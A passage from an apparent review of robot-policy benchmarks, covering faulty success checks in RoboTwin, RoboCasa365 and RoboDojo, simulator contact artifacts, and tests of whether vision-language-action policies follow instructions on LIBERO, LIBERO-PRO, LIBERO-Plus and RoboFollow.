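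X-VLA completed about 1.03 fewer instructions per chain when the blocks were moved, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.89 to 1.16. It completed 459 chains in full, down from 709. New chains changed no policy's score by more than 0.11, which Jiang, Tan and colleagues consider no larger than the noise between runs.

The result for new chains suggests that these policies have not become tuned to the 1,000 chains that everyone uses, and that those chains are not unusually easy. The new chains don't test unfamiliar tasks, because the generator draws on the same 34. The result also doesn't show whether a policy understands the words, since Jiang, Tan and colleagues' small model with no language encoder averages 3.24 on ABC→D.

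The result for new positions is worse. X-VLA's official score of 4.17 overstates how well it performs across the range of positions in its training data, so it is a misleading measure of general block-handling skill. Jiang, Tan and colleagues call this overfitting to a narrow test distribution. They argue that weak generalisation cannot explain the drop, because the new positions are no further from the training data than the old ones.

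The new positions may still simply be harder. A block near the edge of the desk or close against another block could be awkward for any policy, even one never tuned to the benchmark. Having a person steer the arm through both sets of positions would help settle this. Until someone does, the drop is solid evidence that the official score doesn't carry over to other block positions, but weaker evidence about the reason.

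Jiang, Tan and colleagues also note that the later policies lose more completed instructions, though all three lose a similar share of their official score, between 21% and 25%. Chaining also magnifies the losses. Under the simple model with independent instructions, X-VLA's drop from 4.17 to 3.14 corresponds to a fall in success per instruction from about 94% to 85%, and RoboFlamingo's drop corresponds to a fall from about 76% to 69%. Under this model, X-VLA's failure rate per instruction rose to about two and a half times its original level, while RoboFlamingo's rose by less than a third. X-VLA still scored highest after the blocks had moved, so the official test ranked these three policies correctly but overstated their performance.

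## Testing success checks for wrong verdicts

A success check is a short program, and it can have bugs. Benchmark designers usually test it only on scenes where the task went as planned.

### Why a passing demonstration proves little

The usual way to test a check is to run a good demonstration and confirm that the check accepts it. RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, does this automatically. In each candidate scene, a scripted expert that knows the exact position of every object first attempts the task, and the benchmark keeps the scene only if the expert passes. This removes scenes where the task is impossible and would expose a check that rejects everything.

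A check that accepted everything would also pass a test on expert demonstrations. The expert always completes the task in its own way, whereas a learned policy may stop halfway or do the task differently. Song and colleagues give an example of each problem from RoboTwin. In "shake bottle", the check reports success once the robot has lifted the bottle 3 cm, so a robot that never shakes it passes. In "pick dual bottles", the task is to pick up one bottle with each arm, but the check also requires both bottles to be at the centre of the table, so a robot that picks them up and holds them elsewhere fails. The expert shakes the bottle in the first task and brings both bottles to the centre in the second, so its demonstrations reveal neither mistake.

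A better test includes incomplete attempts that should fail and unusual attempts that should pass. Someone has to create these on purpose.

### How SimAudit finds errors

In November 2026, Song and colleagues published SimAudit, a tool that uses a large language model (LLM) to create such attempts. Its four steps are read, guess, stage and review. RoboTwin's "place object stand" task, where the robot might have to put a computer mouse on a stand, illustrates each step.

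In the reading step, the LLM first uses only the instruction to write down what must be true for the task to be done. It then uses only the code to write down what the check accepts. Doing these separately keeps the code from influencing how the LLM interprets the instruction. For this task, the instruction requires the mouse to be on the stand. The code accepts any scene where the mouse is within 3 cm of the stand horizontally and both grippers have received a command to open. It doesn't check the mouse's height or whether the mouse touches the stand.

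The LLM then makes at most four guesses about where the two descriptions differ. For each guess, it describes a scene, predicts the check's verdict and the opposite verdict a person would give, and identifies the line of code responsible. One guess in this example was that the check would report success if the robot held the mouse above the stand and never put it down.

The LLM tests a guess by writing a short program that produces the scene in the unmodified simulator, using the benchmark's own robot motions where possible. In this case, the robot grasped the mouse, carried it over the stand and received the command to open its gripper. The check reported success on the next physics step, and the episode ended with the mouse still in the gripper, 21 cm above the stand.

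To review a case, SimAudit reruns the program with several cameras, and a model that didn't write the program judges the pictures. This reviewer sees the instruction and the check's verdicts but not the code. It rejects the case if the pictures don't show the supposed mistake, or if the program could produce the scene only by moving an object to an impossible position, such as floating in mid-air.

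Song and colleagues ran SimAudit on 142 tasks from RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa365 (a kitchen benchmark) and RoboDojo (which has both simulated and real tasks). The LLM made the maximum of four guesses per task, 568 in all, and the check returned the predicted verdict in 183 cases. The review rejected about two-thirds of those cases, and removing duplicates left 61 defects in 49 tasks, 40 of them phantom successes and 21 silent failures. On RoboTwin, the review rejected 37 cases because the scene was physically unrealistic, 19 because the pictures contradicted the claim or showed a reasonable success, and 3 because the pictures didn't show the scene.

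*FailBench* (2026), a test of models that judge pictures, reports from an informal look at their errors that they tend to call ambiguous scenes successes. A reviewer with this habit would miss some phantom successes and report silent failures that aren't real. Two human annotators therefore examined all 61 defects independently, and both confirmed every one. They also checked 50 randomly chosen cases that the reviewer had rejected and found no real defects.

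The 61 defects are therefore well supported, but they are a minimum. The LLM made only four guesses per task, so it could have missed others, including in tasks with no confirmed defect.

### Five causes and three error profiles

Song and colleagues assigned each defect one main cause.

| Cause | Defects | Example | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | 17 | "Shake bottle" doesn't test for shaking | Phantom success |
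| Unstated requirement | 15 | A digit 8 fails after a half turn, although it looks the same | Silent failure |
| Proxy signal | 16 | The code reads the command sent to the gripper, not the state of its fingers | Phantom success (10) or silent failure (6) |
| Loose geometry | 10 | A straw lying across the rim of a cup counts as in the cup | Phantom success |
| Transient success | 3 | A stack of three blocks passes while it is toppling | Phantom success |

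RoboTwin's checks treat the gripper as open when the last command was above 0.8 and as closed when it was below 0.2, which causes both false successes and false failures. The fingers take time to respond, so a check can register a release while they are still closed around the object. In "place empty cup", a rollout fails if the policy's last command was 0.7, even if the cup is standing on its coaster with the arm out of the way.

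Some of these phantom successes are less serious than they sound. In 10 of RoboTwin's 20, the robot was still holding the object when the episode ended. Song and colleagues let those ten simulations continue, and each object ended up in the right place. If the policy would have gone on to release the object, the check only gave it credit early. But a policy that stops while still holding the object gets the same credit for an unfinished task, and the recorded episode can't show whether the policy would have let go.

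Thresholds that the instruction doesn't mention can also cause silent failures. *OpenRUA* (2026), which tests agents that control robots by writing programs, examines 413 failed episodes from three benchmarks. In 14 of them, the agent pulled a drawer out 62 to 136 mm and stopped, but the check required more than 140 mm. People might disagree about whether a drawer is open at 62 mm, but few would say it is open at 140 mm and not at 136 mm.

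The three benchmarks that Song and colleagues audited make quite different mistakes.

| Benchmark | Tasks with a defect | Phantom successes | Silent failures | Most common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 25 | 20 | 11 | Proxy signal |
| RoboCasa365 | 13 | 17 | 1 | Loose geometry |
| RoboDojo | 11 | 3 | 9 | Unstated requirement |

Many of RoboCasa365's tasks share the same placement code, which tests only contact and horizontal distance, so they share its mistakes. For example, it counts fruit lying beside an overturned colander as in the colander. RoboDojo's most frequent problem is that it requires a particular orientation for objects that look the same after a half turn, such as a tape measure. RoboDojo's errors mostly make success rates too low, so simulated success rates are not always too high.

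### Repairing a check

To find out how much these defects affect published scores, Song and colleagues repaired the checks and left the tasks unchanged. They first replaced proxy signals with measurements of the physical state. A repaired check treats an object as held while the gripper's fingers exert force on it, and as released once they stop. They then added conditions that the instruction requires and removed ones it doesn't mention. Finally, they required all the conditions to stay true for one second, so the toppling stack no longer passes.

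A repair can make a check too strict or leave the original defect in place, so the researchers tested for both. The repaired checks accepted 1,233 episodes by the benchmarks' scripted experts, which suggests that they hadn't become too strict. The researchers used the scenes that had revealed the 61 defects to test whether the defects were gone. In these tests, the repaired check ran alongside the original and did not affect the simulation.

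Like the benchmarks' original validation, the first test can miss a check that wrongly rejects unusual but valid attempts, because it only shows that the repaired check still accepts the expert's way of doing the task. The one-second rule also adds a requirement that no instruction states. Most people would take it for granted for a stack of blocks, but perhaps not for an object that the robot only has to lift.

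### How much the scores change

Suppose a policy has a reported success rate r, and the repaired check rejects a share f of its successes and accepts a share g of its failures. The corrected rate is

r − f × r + g × (1 − r).

Song and colleagues report these shares for π₀.₅, a widely used VLA, which originally scored 46.2% across RoboTwin's 50 tasks. The repaired checks rejected 10.2% of its successes and accepted 1.6% of its failures:

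46.2 − 0.102 × 46.2 + 0.016 × 53.8 = 46.2 − 4.71 + 0.86 = 42.35.

This matches their corrected score of 42.3%, apart from rounding. The verdict changed in about 5.6% of rollouts, but the score fell by only 3.9 points because some of the changes cancelled out.

The changes are also uneven, which the average doesn't show. In the "click bell" task, the simulator can register contact when the gripper is still up to 2 cm from the bell, and the original check counts this as a press. π₀.₅ always stopped the gripper above the bell without touching it, so it lost all its successes on this task. X-VLA's success rate fell from 95% to 20%. LingBot-VA, a policy that predicts future video along with its movements, kept all its successes because it did press the bell.

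The opposite happened in "move stapler pad", where the robot has to put a stapler on a mat. The original check gave Evo-1, another VLA, no successes because it required an angle that isn't in the instruction, and the stapler was always a few degrees off. With the repaired check, Evo-1 succeeded in most episodes.

The number of defects of a given kind is a poor guide to how much they affect scores, because the effect depends on how often real policies end up in the situations that a check gets wrong. Only 3 of the 61 defects are transient successes, but these account for 50 of the 175 successes that the five RoboTwin policies lost. Pressing something without touching it accounts for another 92.

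All five RoboTwin policies lost between 2.7 and 3.9 points. On RoboCasa365, four policies lost between 1.5 and 3.8 points and two were unaffected. The six policies tested on RoboDojo gained between 0.9 and 9.1 points. The RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo results cover only tasks with a known defect (13 and 11 tasks, respectively), so the effect on the full benchmarks would be smaller.

No policy changed its place in the rankings, though two nearly swapped on RoboDojo. Rex-M1 led VPP there by 35.5% to 30.0% before the repairs and by 40.0% to 39.1% afterwards. The final lead was only one rollout, since the benchmark has 11 tasks with ten layouts each.

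### When a faster policy seems better

Another audit, published two months earlier, did find that repairs could reverse rankings. In *Faster and Better?*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) investigated why some methods for making a policy run faster also raised its scores on some tasks. These methods approximate the policy's calculations, for example by reusing earlier results, which shouldn't make the robot more skilful.

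To find out why, Chen and colleagues plotted the paths of the objects and the gripper against each check's acceptance region, the area an object must reach to count as delivered. Recording a video of every rollout would have made the evaluation 85% slower, so they watched videos only when a plot looked suspicious.

One suspicious plot came from a task where the robot must pick up bottles and drop them into a bin. A faster version of π₀.₅ knocked a bottle off the table without grasping it, and the bottle rolled into the acceptance region. In "place shoe", the instruction is only to put the shoe on the mat, but the check also requires the toe to point the same way as in the demonstrations. The original policy failed after putting the shoe down facing right, while a faster version passed with the shoe facing left.

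The table gives success rates before and after a change to the check. The change repairs the check in the first three tasks and only widens its tolerance in "scan object".

| Task | Change to the check | Original policy | Faster version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put bottles dustbin | The gripper must have been above the bin just before the bottle entered it | 24% → 24% | 28% → 22% |
| Place shoe | The toe may point either way | 65% → 74% | 68% → 69% |
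| Rotate QR code | The robot no longer has to lower the code to the table and let go | 56% → 66% | 59% → 60% |
| Scan object | The alignment tolerance is 50 mm instead of 25 mm | 31% → 58% | 36% → 50% |

In all four tasks, the original policy goes from behind to ahead. The bin repair is unusual because it depends on what happened before the bottle reached its final position. Chen and colleagues found that a bottle takes about a quarter of a second to fall into the bin, and they required the gripper to have been above the bin within that time.

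The last row is harder to interpret because the instruction doesn't give a distance. Neither tolerance is obviously right, and the choice between them determines which policy scores higher. Reporting success over a range of tolerances, as Chen and colleagues did for this task, at least shows readers how the result depends on that choice.

These results are for individual tasks, and the whole-number percentages suggest about 100 rollouts each. Leads of 2 to 5 points could easily come from chance at that sample size. The changed verdicts are better evidence than the final ranking, because when only the check changes, the old and new versions can score the same recorded rollouts.

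Chen and colleagues found 22 bugs and four broader design limitations in seven benchmarks, including LIBERO and two altered versions of it, LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus. Nine of the bugs are mismatches between instructions, checks and demonstrations. Six give the policy the wrong instruction or a faulty starting scene, and seven make it impossible to repeat a test exactly. In one RoboCasa task, the robot has to move drinkware from one counter to another, but the program sometimes used the same counter as the start and the destination, so the task was complete before the robot moved. After the bug was fixed, π₀.₅'s success rate on the task fell from 20% to 0%.

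The two audits found different faults in the success check for RoboTwin's "adjust bottle" task. Song and colleagues found that it doesn't test the bottle's orientation, and Chen and colleagues that it restricts the bottle's sideways position, which the instruction doesn't mention. A single audit can evidently find one mistake in a check and miss another.

### Why only one audit reversed the rankings

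A faulty check can affect two versions of the same policy unequally. In the shoe task, the faster version tended to behave differently from the original, and the check happened to score that behavior favorably.

Repairing a check reverses the order of two policies only if it raises the lower policy's score relative to the higher one's by more than the gap between them. On RoboTwin, the repairs by Song and colleagues lowered every policy's score by 2.7 to 3.9 points, so they couldn't have reordered any pair more than 1.2 points apart. Only LingBot-VA and its relative LingBot-VLA 2.0 were that close, and both lost 3.1 points, so their order didn't change. In "place shoe", the gap was only 3 points, and the repair raised the original policy's score by 9 points and the faster version's by 1.

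Averaging over many tasks also makes a reversal less likely. On "click bell", the repair lowered X-VLA's score by 75 points and left LingBot-VA's unchanged, but this is only one of 50 tasks in the overall score. Such errors are therefore fairly unlikely to reverse a large difference in a benchmark's average, though they could reverse a small difference between versions of one policy on one task, which developers often use to decide whether a change helped.

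### Failures caused by the simulator

A check can also give the right verdict when the simulation is wrong. In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues traced the cause of cans flying out of a basket in RoboTwin. In one episode, LingBot-VA put the can in the basket and let go. In one 4-millisecond physics step, the can's speed then rose from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although the robot was not touching it. The check correctly reported that the can was not in the basket, so this was not a silent failure as Song and colleagues use the term.

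The fault was in PhysX, the physics simulator. A fixed numerical cutoff in its collision code didn't work for the small pieces that make up a thin wall. PhysX therefore calculated that the can and the wall overlapped by about 2 cm when they weren't touching, and pushed them apart in one step.

Zhou and colleagues call such events contact artifacts. Their tool, SimuGuard, records every physics step and flags objects that suddenly move faster than gravity or the robot's contact can explain. On five tasks with thin-walled containers, 40 of LingBot-VA's 44 failures contained an artifact. The scripted expert failed in 22 scenes of the can task, and 16 of those failures also contained an artifact. RoboTwin discards any scene in which its expert fails, so these failures never appeared in the results.

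A failed rollout that contains an artifact might have failed anyway. When Zhou and colleagues replayed the 40 failures with the same robot movements but a much gentler push, 21 became successes. Nineteen successful rollouts also contained an artifact, and 10 of those failed on replay. In the can task, for example, a can sometimes flew up and landed back in the basket. Counting the changes in both directions raised LingBot-VA's success rate on the five tasks from 83.1% to 87.3%. Excluding every affected rollout would have raised it to 98.0%.

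Correcting the cutoff is cleaner than correcting the scores afterwards. In new rollouts with the corrected software, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 attempts on these tasks, up from 89, and no artifacts occurred. Its results on 39 other tasks hardly changed, with 719 successes in 780 attempts compared with 721 before. LingBot-VA had trailed another policy, HyVLA, by 89 to 90, but after the correction it led by 98 to 94. Zhou and colleagues consider the new lead small enough to be due to chance.

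People still need to review the events SimuGuard flags, because fewer than a third of those that human reviewers examined on the RoboDojo and RoboLab benchmarks were real artifacts.

### What is known about LIBERO, CALVIN and SimplerEnv

Song and colleagues did not run SimAudit on LIBERO, CALVIN or SimplerEnv. Chen and colleagues audited LIBERO but not the other two. Jiang and colleagues examined all three for other problems, but they relied on the benchmarks' own checks, so their results can't show whether the verdicts were right. None of these studies gives an error rate for the three benchmarks' checks.

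LIBERO has at least one confirmed fault in its scoring rules. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of robot agents, reports that the original test for whether one object is inside another wrongly accepts some cases. The test treats the object as a single point, which may be why. In *LIBERO-X*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues introduce a newer benchmark based on LIBERO that tests policies at five levels of difficulty and adds a condition to prevent this error. LIBERO also stops at the first success, so it has nothing like the one-second rule.

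The problems Chen and colleagues found in LIBERO itself are in the simulation rather than the success checks. LIBERO doesn't specify which version of its physics software, MuJoCo, to use, and different versions produce slightly different camera images. On one task with a bowl, π₀.₅ succeeded 62% of the time with version 3.8.1 and 88% with version 3.3.2. Many objects are also far too light. A plate weighs 11.5 grams, whereas a real one weighs about 150. When Chen and colleagues gave a mug a realistic weight, π₀.₅'s success rate at putting it in the microwave fell from 94% to 60%. Part of that drop may have occurred because π₀.₅ was trained on demonstrations with the lighter mug.

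Zhou and colleagues found contact artifacts in only 2 of 400 LIBERO episodes. They also found objects partly inside the floor or table in 650 of LIBERO's 2,000 stored starting scenes. The simulator pushes these objects out before the policy starts moving the robot, and the success rate of π₀.₅ was about the same with and without the overlaps.

The other weaknesses of these benchmarks, such as LIBERO accepting a bowl that is still in the gripper or SimplerEnv accepting a robot that opens all three drawers, are inferred from the code. In SimAudit's terms, they are guesses that someone still has to stage and review. About two-thirds of SimAudit's own guesses failed at staging, so it is too early to call these defects. It is also unclear how often real policies would run into them. The best policies on LIBERO fail only about 2% of the time, and silent failures can't exceed that, so any large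 error would have to consist of phantom successes.

SimAudit cost an average of $0.78 in LLM fees and took 18 minutes per task, so auditing all 130 LIBERO tasks would cost about $100 and take about 39 hours, plus the work of connecting the tool to a new simulator. People would also have to label a sample of ordinary rollouts to turn the list of defects into an error rate. Wan and colleagues recommend reporting false acceptances and false rejections separately, with the number of labels used for each.

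## Testing whether the instruction decided what the robot did

Even a perfect success check can't show whether a robot put a bowl on a plate because of the instruction or would have done so regardless. To find out, researchers usually change the instruction and keep the scene the same.

### What each change can show

There are several versions of this test, and a low score means something different in each.

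| Test | If success drops or is low | If success stays high |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the instruction or replace it with nonsense | The text affected the movements, perhaps only because odd input disrupts the policy | The scene alone was enough to identify the task |
| Shuffle the words | Word order mattered, or the odd text disrupted the policy | The policy needed the words at most, not their order |
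| Paraphrase the instruction | The policy depends on familiar wording | The policy understands both wordings or ignores both |
| Ask for another object in the same scene | The policy ignored the request or couldn't carry it out | The instruction decided which object the robot moved |
| Use scenes that allow several tasks | The policy chose the wrong task or lacked the skill | The policy used the instruction to choose |

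Paraphrasing is the easiest of these tests to misread. A policy with its text input disconnected would pass perfectly, so a good result suggests understanding only if another test shows that the instruction affects what the robot does. In the last two tests, it also helps to record what the robot did instead.

### When the scene gives the task away

Making the instructions unreadable lowers LIBERO scores much more on some suites than on others. In LIBERO-Goal, all ten tasks share one scene, so only the instruction can identify the task. In LIBERO-Object, as *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) points out, each target comes with its own set of distractors. A policy can learn to pick up the tomato sauce whenever it sees a particular group of groceries, without reading the instruction.

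Dong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Language Matter?*, translated LIBERO's instructions into nine other languages. With French instructions, OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, scored 97.6% on LIBERO-Object, compared with 98.4% in English. On LIBERO-Goal, French lowered its score from 97.9% to 15.2%, not far above the 10% that a skilled robot would get by picking one of the ten tasks at random. The high LIBERO-Object score is therefore not enough to show that the policy understands French.

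Jiang, Cao and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced either the nouns or the whole instruction. These are their success rates for π₀.₅:

| Instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.8% | 98.2% | 98.0% | 92.4% |
| Random nouns | 99.0% | 96.6% | 81.5% | 94.2% |
| Unrelated sentence | 66.4% | 64.9% | 11.7% | 78.6% |

π₀.₅ still completed most of the LIBERO-Goal tasks when the nouns in the instructions were replaced with random ones. It can't have identified the task from the scene, so it presumably relied on the remaining words, such as "turn on" or "open".

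The LIBERO-Object result shows why a drop in success is weak evidence of understanding. The groceries still identify the task when the instruction is unrelated, yet π₀.₅ lost about a third of its successes. The unrelated instruction must have disrupted the policy by some means other than withholding information. A blander replacement may do less damage. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something". With the paper's own steering method added, π₀ still scored 96.2% on LIBERO-Object but only 5.4% on LIBERO-Goal.

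### A policy that cannot read

Jiang, Tan and colleagues went further with their small policy, which has no language encoder. It consists of an image encoder and a small network that outputs movements, and has 0.09 billion parameters, compared with OpenVLA's 7 billion.

| LIBERO suite | No language encoder | OpenVLA | Best published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 99.0% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| Object | 100.0% | 88.4% | 100.0% |
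| Goal | 98.8% | 79.2% | 99.5% |
| Long | 92.4% | 53.7% | 98.8% |

Because LIBERO's instructions come from a fixed public list, the policy can use the task's index to look up a learned vector that replaces the sentence. It can then identify the task without understanding the words in the instruction.

The result shows that a policy can score well on LIBERO without reading language, but not that it can do so without knowing which task to perform. Without the index, the policy could not tell which of LIBERO-Goal's ten tasks to perform and would pick the right one about a tenth of the time. Its 98.8% score therefore depends almost completely on the index. The policy is limited because a new sentence, even "place the bowl on the plate" instead of "put the bowl on the plate", has no index.

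Jiang, Tan and colleagues trained and tuned the policy separately for each suite and reported the best of several saved versions. This inflates the scores a little but hardly matters for proving that the shortcut exists. The same design scored much lower on other benchmarks, with 60.4% on the standard version of RoboTwin 2.0 (the best published result is 95.8%) and 0% on SimplerEnv's WidowX tasks. These low scores don't prove that those benchmarks test whether a policy reads the instruction, because such a small policy may lack the skill to do the tasks.

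### Asking for another object in view

Replacing the target is a more direct test than corrupting the text, because the new instruction is as clear as the old one. *When Vision Overrides Language* builds 50 tasks of this kind from LIBERO's scenes. Jiang, Cao and colleagues replaced the target in LIBERO-Object tasks, where the original instruction names only one of the six objects in each scene. They also ran the test on real robots in six scenes. They tested two VLAs, π₀.₅ and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, and two policies that also learn to predict video, FastWAM and LingBot-VA.

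| Setting | Policy | Completed the requested task | Completed the old task |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object | π₀.₅ | 11.5% | 69.5% |
| LIBERO-Object | GR00T N1.7 | 0.5% | 90.9% |
| LIBERO-Object | FastWAM | 0.0% | 95.0% |
| LIBERO-Object | LingBot-VA | 1.3% | 84.4% |
| Real robot | π₀.₅ | 5.8% | 74.2% |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 3.3% | 90.8% |

Lack of skill can't explain these results, since the robots competently picked up the wrong object. The alternative objects were within reach, and the LIBERO-Object training data included examples of picking up each of them, though not in the same scenes.

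π₀.₅ did somewhat better in a similar experiment in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*. After a swap, it completed the requested task in 28% of episodes, the scene's usual task in 30% and neither in 42%. The two experiments may differ in their scenes and training, but even in the more favourable one, the new instruction did no better than the old habit.

One possible explanation is that the policy's network doesn't retain the new target's name. To test this, Jiang, Cao and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal activity. The probes identified the requested object almost perfectly in both π₀.₅ and GR00T N1.7, so the information was present in both networks, but the robots rarely went for that object.

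This result is not very surprising, because the probes read the activity at the positions where the instruction enters the network, and the instruction includes the object's name. It does rule out the explanation that training on robot data erased the name. Other measurements suggest what went wrong. Before training on LIBERO-Object, the policies' activity for different instructions was grouped mainly by object, and afterwards mainly by scene. In one example, the network's attention from the words "BBQ sauce" stayed on the tomato sauce, which the robot then grasped. Jiang, Cao and colleagues say that none of this establishes a cause.

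The training data makes such habits easy to learn. *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit of VLA training datasets in which fewer than 2% of the instructions were linguistically unique.

### LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus

Two altered versions of LIBERO made these problems widely known in October 2025. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changes one of five things about a task: the objects' appearance, their starting positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself, or the surroundings. Position changes keep the instruction the same, and task changes ask for a different object or action. The researchers tested OpenVLA, π₀ and π₀.₅ with 50 runs per task.

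Scores above 90% fell to 0% in several of these tests, especially when the objects were moved or the task was changed. π₀.₅ did best, scoring 38% on LIBERO-Goal after the objects were moved, while OpenVLA and π₀ scored 0%.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues also altered a task involving salad dressing. When they replaced the dressing with a can of alphabet soup, the policy grasped the soup. When they removed the dressing, the gripper closed on air where the bottle had been. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx" or a random string of letters, the arm made nearly the same movement as before and still delivered the dressing.

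These examples are good evidence that the policy was repeating a familiar movement, but weak evidence about whether it used the instruction. The salad dressing task comes from LIBERO-Object, where the scene reveals the target. Jiang, Cao and colleagues found that nonsense text can ruin performance in LIBERO-Goal, where the scene doesn't reveal the target. The failures after the objects moved are also weak evidence about language, because a policy might correctly interpret the instruction to fetch the dressing and still reach for the place where the dressing always stood in training.

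*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varies the layout, the camera's viewpoint, the robot's starting pose, the instruction, the lighting, the background and sensor noise. Modest changes to factors such as the camera or the starting pose lowered success from 95% to below 30%. Changing the instruction had much less effect, and *LangGap* gives the drop as 25.3%. After further experiments, Fei and colleagues concluded that policies "tend to ignore language instructions completely". "Completely" is too strong for the policies that Jiang, Cao and colleagues tested, because an unrelated sentence lowered each policy's success on LIBERO-Goal by at least 85 points.

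### Wrong prompts and falling objects

Jiang, Tan and colleagues object that many of the altered inputs fall outside the policies' training data. A drop in performance may therefore mean that the policy generalises poorly, not that it has memorised the benchmark or ignores language. Researchers need to know which explanation is right to decide what to fix, although it makes no difference to an owner whose robot fails in a new kitchen.

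Some of the zeros also came from errors in the benchmark's code. Chen and colleagues audited LIBERO-PRO and found that its code took the instruction from a filename that nobody had updated when the task changed. In one task, the policy received "turn on the stove" while the success check required the stove to be off, so a robot that followed the instruction would always fail. In a test with new surroundings, the code loaded object positions saved for a living-room table into a kitchen scene, so the objects started in midair, fell and bounced off the table.

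LIBERO-Plus had prompt errors too. Its code sometimes added technical information about the task to the end of the instruction. In other cases, the policy received text meant to tell a language model how to rewrite the instruction.

Chen and colleagues fixed the bugs and ran π₀.₅ again on a subset of LIBERO-PRO.

| LIBERO-PRO test | Before the fixes | After the fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial, objects moved | 46.4% | 51.4% |
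| Object, objects moved | 16.8% | 18.6% |
| Spatial, task changed | 0.4% | 53.2% |
| Object, task changed | 0.0% | 10.6% |

The scores with moved objects barely changed, so bugs don't explain those failures. The score for changed tasks in LIBERO-Spatial, however, rose by 52.8 points, so the original figure was almost entirely due to an error in the benchmark. The corrected score for changed tasks in LIBERO-Object is still only 10.6%. In a separate experiment, Jiang, Cao and colleagues measured a similar 11.5% when they asked π₀.₅ for another object in the same suite, so the model does seem to follow few changed requests there.

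### Newer scores on the altered benchmarks

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, tested newer training methods on LIBERO-PRO, before Chen and colleagues reported the bugs. APT first trains the part of the policy that produces movements on images alone and adds language later. LangForce, a rival method, strengthens the statistical link between words and movements. Averaged over the four suites, the scores are:

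| Policy | Objects moved | Task changed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA and π₀ | 0% | 0% |
| π₀.₅ | 21% | 1% |
| LangForce | 7% | 21% |
| Best version of APT | 27% | 28% |

LangForce beats π₀.₅ when the task changes but does worse when the objects are moved and the instruction stays the same. Xu and colleagues suggest that LangForce relies so heavily on the instruction that it makes too little use of the camera images. They also report that when objects were moved in LIBERO-Goal, APT mostly followed the instruction but often hit obstacles, so some of its failures there were not caused by misunderstanding the instruction.

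The comparison with π₀.₅ may be unfair. On changed tasks in LIBERO-Spatial, Xu and colleagues list π₀.₅ at 1% and their best policy at 62%. The 1% resembles the score that Chen and colleagues got before the fixes, whereas a policy given the wrong instructions could hardly reach 62%. If the bug affected only the π₀.₅ result, the fair comparison is closer to 62% against 53%. The two papers also report different scores for π₀.₅ with moved objects in LIBERO-Spatial, 20% in one and 46.4% in the other, although the bugs hardly affected that test. The ranking of these policies is uncertain until someone reruns all of them on the repaired benchmark.

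Overall scores on LIBERO-Plus are also hard to interpret because only one of its seven kinds of change concerns the instruction. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) compares new policies with their baselines on 1,506 LIBERO-Plus tasks. One new policy improved a lot on tasks with a changed camera, where it succeeded 71 times when its baseline failed and failed 9 times when its baseline succeeded. This improvement is useful, but a policy could achieve it without getting better at following instructions.

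### Scenes with more than one sensible task

A benchmark can also force policies to use the instruction by training them in scenes that allow many tasks. Guo and colleagues built RoboFollow, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, on this principle. They measure how much a scene leaves open by its scene entropy:

H = −Σₛ p(s) Σₜ p(t | s) log₂ p(t | s).

Here p(s) is the share of training recordings that come from scene s, and p(t | s) is the share of those that show task t. If each scene has only one task, the entropy is 0 bits and the instruction adds no information about the task beyond what the scene gives. A scene with 16 equally common tasks has an entropy of log₂ 16, or 4 bits.

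RoboFollow has 75 training tasks in six groups that share a starting scene, with 16, 16, 16, 16, 7 and 4 tasks. Each task has 50 recordings, so each group counts in proportion to its number of tasks:

H = (64/75) × log₂ 16 + (7/75) × log₂ 7 + (4/75) × log₂ 4 = 3.782 bits.

By the same definition, LIBERO averages 0.880 bits, with 0 bits each for LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Object, 0.200 for LIBERO-Long and 3.322 for LIBERO-Goal. The high value for LIBERO-Goal fits the finding that nonsense instructions hurt performance most in that suite.

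High scene entropy forces a policy to use the task label, but the policy could still do well on the training instructions without understanding their wording, by treating each one as an index into the 75 tasks. RoboFollow therefore has four levels, L0 to L3, which change the layout, the wording or both. The table shows the levels for a task where the robot has to pick up "the block to the right of the red ball". It also gives π₀.₅'s average intent score with and without the instruction. The intent score measures whether the robot attempted the right thing.

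| Level | Change | Example | With instruction | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | As in training | 92.1% | 14.9% |
| L1 | Layout | The red and green balls swap places | 56.0% | 8.0% |
| L2 | Wording | "The block to the left of the red cylinder", which is the same block | 38.5% | 14.3% |
| L3 | Layout and wording | The balls swap places, and the robot has to pick up the block to the right of the green ball | 36.1% | 12.0% |

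Across all levels, π₀.₅ averages 55.7% with the instruction and 12.3% with an empty one, so it clearly uses the text. The scores at L1 to L3 suggest that it uses much of the text as a label. In the scenes with balls and blocks, its intent score falls from 99.1% at L0 to 45.5% at L1, where the words are the same but the correct block is in a different place. The older π₀'s score falls from 98.2% to 0%.

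Clumsiness explains little of this. π₀.₅'s average execution score, which measures whether it physically completed the stages, is 53.0%, only slightly below its intent score. All the movements needed at L1 to L3 also occur in the training data, so the robot doesn't have to learn a new skill.

One group of tasks concerns the route, which the checks in LIBERO and SimplerEnv ignore. A training instruction might be to "avoid passing over the red slab". At L2, this becomes "pass over the green slab", which the benchmark treats as the same route, and the slab's final orientation is also worded differently. π₀.₅'s completion rate on these tasks falls from 81.3% to 0. The test is a little harsh, because the two phrases are equivalent only if there is no third route.

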